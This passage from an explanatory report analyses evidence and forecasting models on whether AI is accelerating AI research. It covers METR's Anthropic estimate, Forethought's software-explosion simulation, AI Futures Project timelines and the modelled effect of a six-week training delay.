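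The last row shows Tadepalli's case: if Anthropic expanded its experiments along with its labour, the labour speed-up that Cotra infers falls by half or more. In the rows with a compute shortage, the inferred speed-up is higher. But a labour speed-up of 42 is far above anything staff report, so METR's finding is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage unless software sped up by much less than three times.

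For the fourth step, we can use the growth model, assuming that R is 1 and that researchers don't duplicate each other's work. Suppose software used to triple every year and has improved at twice that pace for six months. It is now half a year ahead of its old trend, which makes it 1.73 times better than it would have been. Each further improvement therefore takes 1.73 times as much research effort as it would on the old trend. Keeping up the doubled pace takes 2 × 1.73, or about 3.5, times the effort on the old trend. With a labour share of one half, that requires about 12 times the labour.

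If software had improved at three times its old pace, the same calculation would give 81 times the labour, so Cotra's figure of ten fits only the lower end of her range for software. If experiment compute increases as much as labour, the results are 3.5 and 9 times. These are more plausible, which gives some support to Tadepalli's view that Anthropic's researchers also got more chips.

Cotra stresses that her figure is very uncertain. She sees informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models speed them up about 12 times as encouraging for the argument. But people can overestimate how much AI helps them, as METR's first trial with developers showed. If the reports describe speed, and value rises less than speed by the same proportion as in METR's survey, a 12-times speed-up means a roughly 6 to 8 times increase in value.

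Cotra compares a tenfold labour speed-up to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. This is different from having ten times as many employees, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Public data can show whether AI progress has sped up across the field, but not always why. Anthropic points out that METR's time horizon now doubles roughly every four months, down from every seven, which is a 1.75-fold acceleration. But Tadepalli's figure of 131 days, about the same pace, describes the trend since 2023, when AI did very little of the research. A faster trend can therefore appear without much automation, so the index data alone can't establish that AI caused Anthropic's doubling.

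In an August 2026 METR research note, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush searched public records for signs that discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms were accelerating. Discoveries have an advantage over benchmark scores because AI has to find something new, so a company can't train its models on the answers. Of the three fields, algorithms is the closest to AI software.

A count of discoveries can rise for reasons that have little to do with the pace of research. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks. Many of these were presumably easy to find, but no one had looked for them. The number of new discoveries could therefore rise suddenly, then fall once AI had found most of these flaws. A simple count would also give a trivial flaw the same weight as an important one.

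Figures from OpenAI and Google mostly concern how much they use AI. Google has reported the share of its code that is AI-generated, and OpenAI has reported a hundredfold increase in the share of its research compute used to run coding models. In October 2025, OpenAI also announced a goal of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. An intern that can carry out experiments would supply more research labour. To show how much this speeds up progress, OpenAI would need to publish a record of its models' abilities, its experiment compute and its staff numbers, like the one METR examined at Anthropic.

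Anthropic mentions a public figure that shows how much faster AI use can grow than results. Developers saved about a billion code changes on GitHub in 2025, and by mid-2026 they were on course for 14 billion a year. The world's output of useful software is unlikely to have grown 14-fold.

### A one-off gain or a growing loop

METR's estimate compares the average pace over about a year with the average pace before it. Very different patterns of progress can have the same average pace. The table measures progress in years at the old pace, and each row reaches two years of progress after twelve months.

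| Pattern since October 2025 | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump worth a year of progress in month 7, otherwise the old pace | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Pace doubles and stays there | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Pace rises steadily and has tripled after a year | 0.75 | 2.0 | 3.75 |

Only the last pattern looks like a growing loop. Halfway through the first year, it differs from a constant doubled pace by a quarter of a year of progress, which is easy to miss with few models and imprecise scores. The patterns become much easier to tell apart over the next six months.

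The existing data offer some evidence against a one-off jump. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models after Mythos Preview rule one out, because they continue to rise faster than the old trend. He says that the public models alone would also fit a single jump with Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace. An unusually large model could cause such a jump.

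It is much harder to tell from those scores whether the pace has doubled and stayed there or is still rising. Even a rising pace wouldn't show that the loop can sustain itself. In the earlier example of full automation with r at 0.6, the pace was 2.3 times its old level after one year and 3.3 times after two, even though the loop was fading. The pace could also rise for a while because a company moves chips from serving customers to running its own AI workers, which it can do only once.

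The threshold that Cunningham and colleagues derived gives a more direct check. They estimate that the loop sustains itself if research effort doubles each time effective compute doubles. Suppose effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, with software and training compute each tripling. Two years' worth of progress is then an 81-fold gain, or 6.3 doublings. A loop at the threshold would also have raised research effort 81-fold.

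Even if AI had provided no help at the start of the year and sped up labour tenfold by the end, research effort would have risen only 3.2-fold with a labour share of one half. That is 1.7 doublings, so the loop would have had about a quarter of the strength it needs. If it stayed that strong, it would eventually multiply growth by about 1.4. Part of the current doubling would then fade, because that part would have come from AI's contribution rising quickly before the problems became harder.

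This calculation gives only an average, and the latest models have probably added more than the earlier ones. A company could check this by recording how much each new model raises the labour speed-up and how much it improves on the previous model. If the increase in speed-up kept growing relative to the improvement in the model, the feedback loop would be getting stronger, even while the overall pace looked constant.

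## Forecasts that combine the pieces

No AI company has published how much each new model adds to its research labour, so forecasters combine partial measurements with guesses. Some forecasts start from the point when AI can do all the research and estimate how much progress follows. Others start from today's AI and estimate when AI will reach that point.

### How much progress follows full automation

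In Forethought's August 2025 study, Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems of the same ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold. The company never pauses for safety checks or legal advice. Its compute stays fixed, whereas in Forethought's speed-up calculator compute keeps growing.

The forecast first requires an estimate of how much faster software would improve on the day the AI researchers start work. Davidson and Houlden compared several ways of making this estimate.

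| Method | How much faster software improves |
|---|---|
| Five researchers guess the total speed-up | 10x |
| The same researchers guess each source of the speed-up separately | 28x |
| Researchers guess how much a compute shortage would slow them | 21x |
| Forecasters list specific gains from AI that codes as well as the best people | 5x |
| The same forecasters do this for AI that is also superhuman at research | 417x |
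| A simple growth model | 15x |

The five researchers' direct guesses ranged from 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of 5. They were guessing the effect on overall progress, so Davidson and Houlden doubled the figure, assuming that software accounts for half of progress. When the same researchers were asked about fewer bugs, smaller experiments and other gains one by one, their guesses came to almost three times as much. The survey is weak evidence for any particular number because it had so few respondents and the wording affected their answers so much.

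The third method depends on a guess that cutting compute to a tenth would make research 40% slower, which implies a compute share of about 0.22 in the growth model. Greenblatt guesses that researchers would work 2.5 times slower, which implies a share of 0.4.

The growth model's estimate of a 15-fold speedup comes from multiplying two effects. Researchers who think 30 times as fast speed up progress by a factor of 30 to the power 0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers adds a factor of only 30 to the power 0.3, or 2.8, because they duplicate some of each other's work.

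Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They chose low figures partly because weaker AI will already have found many of the easier improvements. For the returns to research effort, r, they used their range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

They also had to guess how far software can improve. A human brain uses roughly 10^24 calculations to learn over a lifetime, and they assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10^28, which is 10,000 times as many. Allowing for uncertainty, AI could become 100 to 1 million times more efficient before it learned as efficiently as people do.

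To estimate how much further it could go, they multiplied seven possible gains over human learning. For example, people might learn 10 to 100,000 times more efficiently if they had much more data, and better data might add a factor of 3 to 300. The product came to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude, and they lowered the upper end to 10 because some gains might overlap. Because the guesses are multiplied, small errors compound. If each of the seven were three times too high, the product would be too high by more than three orders of magnitude.

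Altogether, software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so at that rate this would equal 6 to 16 years of overall AI progress.

### Running the simulation

The simulation then works through one doubling of software at a time:

- Before automation, software doubles every three months, measured by the research labour it provides. If automation makes progress eight times as fast, the first doubling takes 11 days.
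- The better software supplies twice as much AI labour. The next doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, where p measures how much a sudden increase in labour raises the pace. Its median is 0.3.
- After each doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, so that it reaches zero when software reaches its limits.

If software provides half of overall progress, 11 years of overall progress equals 22 years of software progress, or 88 doublings. With every input at its median, software progress starts at eight times its old pace, peaks at about ten times after five months and slows to about five times by the end of the year. The company gets a little over four years of overall progress in that year.

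The next table shows how much progress the first year brings when one input changes and the others stay at their medians.

| Input | Low value | Median | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (2, 8 or 32 times) | 1 year | 4 years | 7 years |
| Returns to research effort, r (0.4, 1.2 or 3.6) | 1 year | 4 years | 11 years |
| Distance to software's limits (6, 11 or 16 years of progress) | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |

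The initial speed-up and r matter most. If either is at its low value, AI improves no faster over the year than it did before automation, because better software only makes up for the missing growth in compute. The limits matter less for a typical result, but they determine whether an extreme one is possible, since software that is six years of progress away from its limits can't provide ten.

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing each input at random from its range. At least three years of progress fit into one year in about 60% of the runs, and at least ten years in about 20%. AI went from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT in three years, and from there to OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in another three. They think 30 years of progress in one year would require a completely new way of building AI, or about 30 orders of magnitude of further efficiency gains.

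Assuming that the company has to retrain its models from scratch barely changed the results. In another version, AI's help grew gradually over five years. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rose to 32%, probably because this version also assumed a higher r and more distant limits.

The two researchers call their model a rough calculation and warn of "garbage in, garbage out". The percentages show how often an outcome occurs if the researchers' input ranges are right, and many of those ranges are guesses. The simulation also doesn't include details of how AI would improve software, so it can't show whether a particular step, such as producing good training data, would delay the rest.

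### When full automation arrives

AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. Its *Takeoff Forecast* starts in March 2027 with a superhuman coder, an AI that matches the best human coder in AI research but works faster and is cheap enough to run in many copies. The forecasters estimate how long people alone would take to reach each later milestone without more training compute, and how much AI would speed them up. If a step would take people four years and AI made them eight times as fast throughout, it would take six months.

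The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced this with a single simulation that runs from today's AI to superintelligence. It includes growth in compute and separates coding from research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the simulation, AI automates coding first. But more code helps little once experiments are scarce, so the fastest explosions depend mainly on better taste, which gets more out of each experiment.

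The two models differ on whether the loop accelerates. In AI 2027, each doubling of AI's speed-up takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the later model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before if only research taste improves. Doublings get faster in 38% of its simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as quickly as in AI 2027. Where doublings don't get faster, growth in compute can still lead to superintelligence, but it takes longer.

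The new model also moved the median date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from expecting AI to help less before it could do all the coding. The old model's creators had unknowingly assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, even though ideas get harder to find. The old model also had a bug that exaggerated how much help weaker AI would provide. The rest came from updated inputs, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for experiments, which the old model had left out.

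These mistakes support the common criticism that the formality of detailed forecasting models can hide guesswork. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, points out that the AI Futures Model has 33 inputs. Changing one of them, which determines whether successive doublings of AI's time horizon get easier, could move the forecast date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

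Kwa's own model has eight inputs. It assumes that AI takes over a growing share of research tasks but never all of them, and that Amdahl's law limits the labour speed-up, so automating 99% of the work makes research labour 100 times as productive. The median simulation reaches that level in 2032. Kwa deliberately leaves out full automation and superhuman research taste, so the result suggests that AI could greatly speed up research within a decade even without them.

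### Checking the forecasts against events

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a long way in both directions, as the table shows. An automated coder is an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. A superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone, can replace the company's human researchers too.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | January 2027 |
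| December 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2031 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The first two dates come from models with median inputs. The third is Daniel Kokotajlo's median in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). His median had been late 2029 three months earlier. The last is the group's overall judgement, which assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

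The November change was mainly due to METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the group's most aggressive. They also calculate that the speed-up was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Earlier in 2026, the blog Second Thoughts had pointed out that, by the forecasters' own estimate, AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted.

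Lifland and colleagues updated their forecast by keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. In half of these, a superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027. Simpler extrapolations of research taste, staff reports and the share of automated work gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic. Keeping only the simulations that match a measurement is also risky when the measurement is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if the true acceleration from all causes were 1.3. If the measured figure is too high, this method discards most of the realistic simulations and keeps those with unusually fast growth. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the expected date moved later.

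Greenblatt also underestimated the acceleration. He forecast 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, well below METR's central estimate, although the top of his range is within what METR considers plausible. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he had argued that Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 was unlikely to come true.

Greenblatt's later Redwood Research article, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, identifies one mistake. He had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, but it turned out to be about 20 times as long. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, he thinks it is one-third to one-half as long as on METR's tasks. AI may therefore speed up easily checked engineering much more than a single measure of ability suggests, while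 the rest of the research improves more slowly.

Todd wrote *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shortly after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which seemed to represent six months of progress in two. He doubted Anthropic staff's estimate of a fourfold productivity gain and preferred Greenblatt's figure of 1.6 times. That would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, too little to explain the jump. He thought it more likely that Anthropic was catching up on the benchmarks or had used an unusually large amount of training compute.

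Todd estimated that an intelligence explosion was three to four years away if existing trends continued, and one to two years away if progress was accelerating. He suggested watching whether the next one or two major models also beat the trend, and Anthropic's did. The later data favour the shorter estimate, although most of them come from a single company.

### The case for a date within a few years

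Cotra gets an even earlier date by assuming that better AI keeps increasing the tenfold labour speed-up she infers at Anthropic. Each improvement then brings the next one sooner, and a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Even with that tenfold figure, the loop is only about a quarter as strong as it must be to sustain acceleration. It could strengthen as AI takes over more of the work, but the extrapolation holds only if this happens very quickly.

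The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind in November. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. AI is still better at finding proofs and counterexamples than at inventing new theories. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research, because companies want methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why. Persistence and the ability to combine known ideas could therefore achieve a lot. As an example, he describes an AI researcher's argument that people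 could have invented the transformer two years earlier from existing ideas.

The analogy is weaker for experiments. Checking a formal proof takes little compute, but testing whether a training method helps a large model may take a lot. Combining known ideas would produce many more candidates to test without reducing the compute each test needs. AI also still struggles to choose and revise its own research questions, as the test by Kirgis and colleagues showed. The mathematical results are strong evidence that AI will soon be very good at the well-defined parts of AI research, but weaker evidence about how quickly the whole process will speed up.

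*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) includes an objection from a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like this happening. Patel agrees that today's systems are less productive in ordinary jobs because they lack basic learning abilities, but his forecast requires AI to become good at AI research first.

### The case for a slower path

Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long doubted the fastest forecasts, debated Kokotajlo in November 2026. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

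The two probabilities are much closer together than the two dates. Erdil thinks an explosion could well happen soon, but that if it doesn't, full automation may take much longer. A median date doesn't show this, since someone with a median of 2040 can still think the next two years are dangerous. Both debaters agreed that the world needs a plan.

Forethought cites an argument by Erdil and Matthew Barnett that a software explosion probably wouldn't raise algorithmic efficiency more than tenfold. At the recent pace, a tenfold gain in effective compute is only about a year of overall progress. A severe shortage of experiment compute could stop an explosion this early.

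Another reason for doubt is that progress in coding may not carry over to research judgement. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, one of the main assumptions behind AI 2027 is that strong coding agents will mature into research agents that understand experiments better. If they don't, human judgement remains the bottleneck even after coding is fully automated.

Forecasters who predict early dates have raised similar doubts. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's Eli Lifland set his own median about a year and a half later than his forecasting model's, in part because training data might run short and the model might contain unknown mistakes. Kokotajlo thought two obstacles were especially plausible: AI is weak at continuing to learn on the job, and it needs far more data than people do. But he also thought larger versions of current systems might automate most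 AI research without overcoming either.

Some observers accept METR's findings but think others have overreacted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also argues that people watching Anthropic and OpenAI should have updated their views months before METR's report.

### What the model implies about a six-week delay

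On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay the main training run of its next model by six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much this delay and two other measures would slow progress.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
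|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| The same wait, but for 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

By comparison, the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's researchers and AI agents would keep looking for better methods during those six weeks. When training began, it would use better software and so make up most of the lost time. The waiting period has a larger effect because it adds a delay every time a new model is ready to help build the next one.

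The estimate depends on research being able to continue almost as well without the new model. If researchers needed a much more capable model to make their next discoveries, delaying its training would also delay those discoveries. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. The figures for the waiting period also assume that the company applies it throughout the acceleration. For the longer wait, they assume that the company applies it even to small model improvements.

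### The inputs behind the disagreement

In Kwa's model, the date of 99% automation depends mainly on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much AI must improve to automate the remaining work. For the second input, METR considers a range of about 4.5-fold to 67-fold growth in effective compute for AI to go from automating 50% of research tasks to 73%.

That difference grows as AI approaches full automation, because the last tasks are the hardest. Going from 50% to 99% automation would take about 1,000 times as much effective compute at the low end of the range, and over 200 million times as much at the high end.

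Forecasters also disagree about how much of AI research is already automated. By Amdahl's law, the tenfold labour speed-up that Cotra infers at Anthropic would mean AI does 90% of the work, while Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold speed-up would mean 60%. The table shows how long it would take to reach 99% from each starting point if effective compute keeps growing about 13-fold a year, the rate in Kwa's model for early 2026.

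| Labour speed-up now | If 50% to 73% takes 4.5-fold growth | If it takes 67-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 2.5x | 2.4 years | 6.9 years |

Varying two inputs that nobody has measured well moves the date from early 2028 to late 2033. Faster progress would bring all four dates forward, while a slowdown in chips would push them back. A later date, such as Erdil's median of 2040, would require a much slower rise in automation than this range allows, slower growth in the inputs, or some tasks that AI can't learn for a long time.

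The labour share has little effect on the date of full automation in Kwa's model, even though it made a large difference to the estimates of r. Until that date, automated labour and compute both grow quickly, so research speeds up regardless of which matters more. Once AI does all the research, a software explosion has to run on a fixed number of chips, and the labour share becomes crucial. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the date of full automation but disagree sharply about software progress in the following year.
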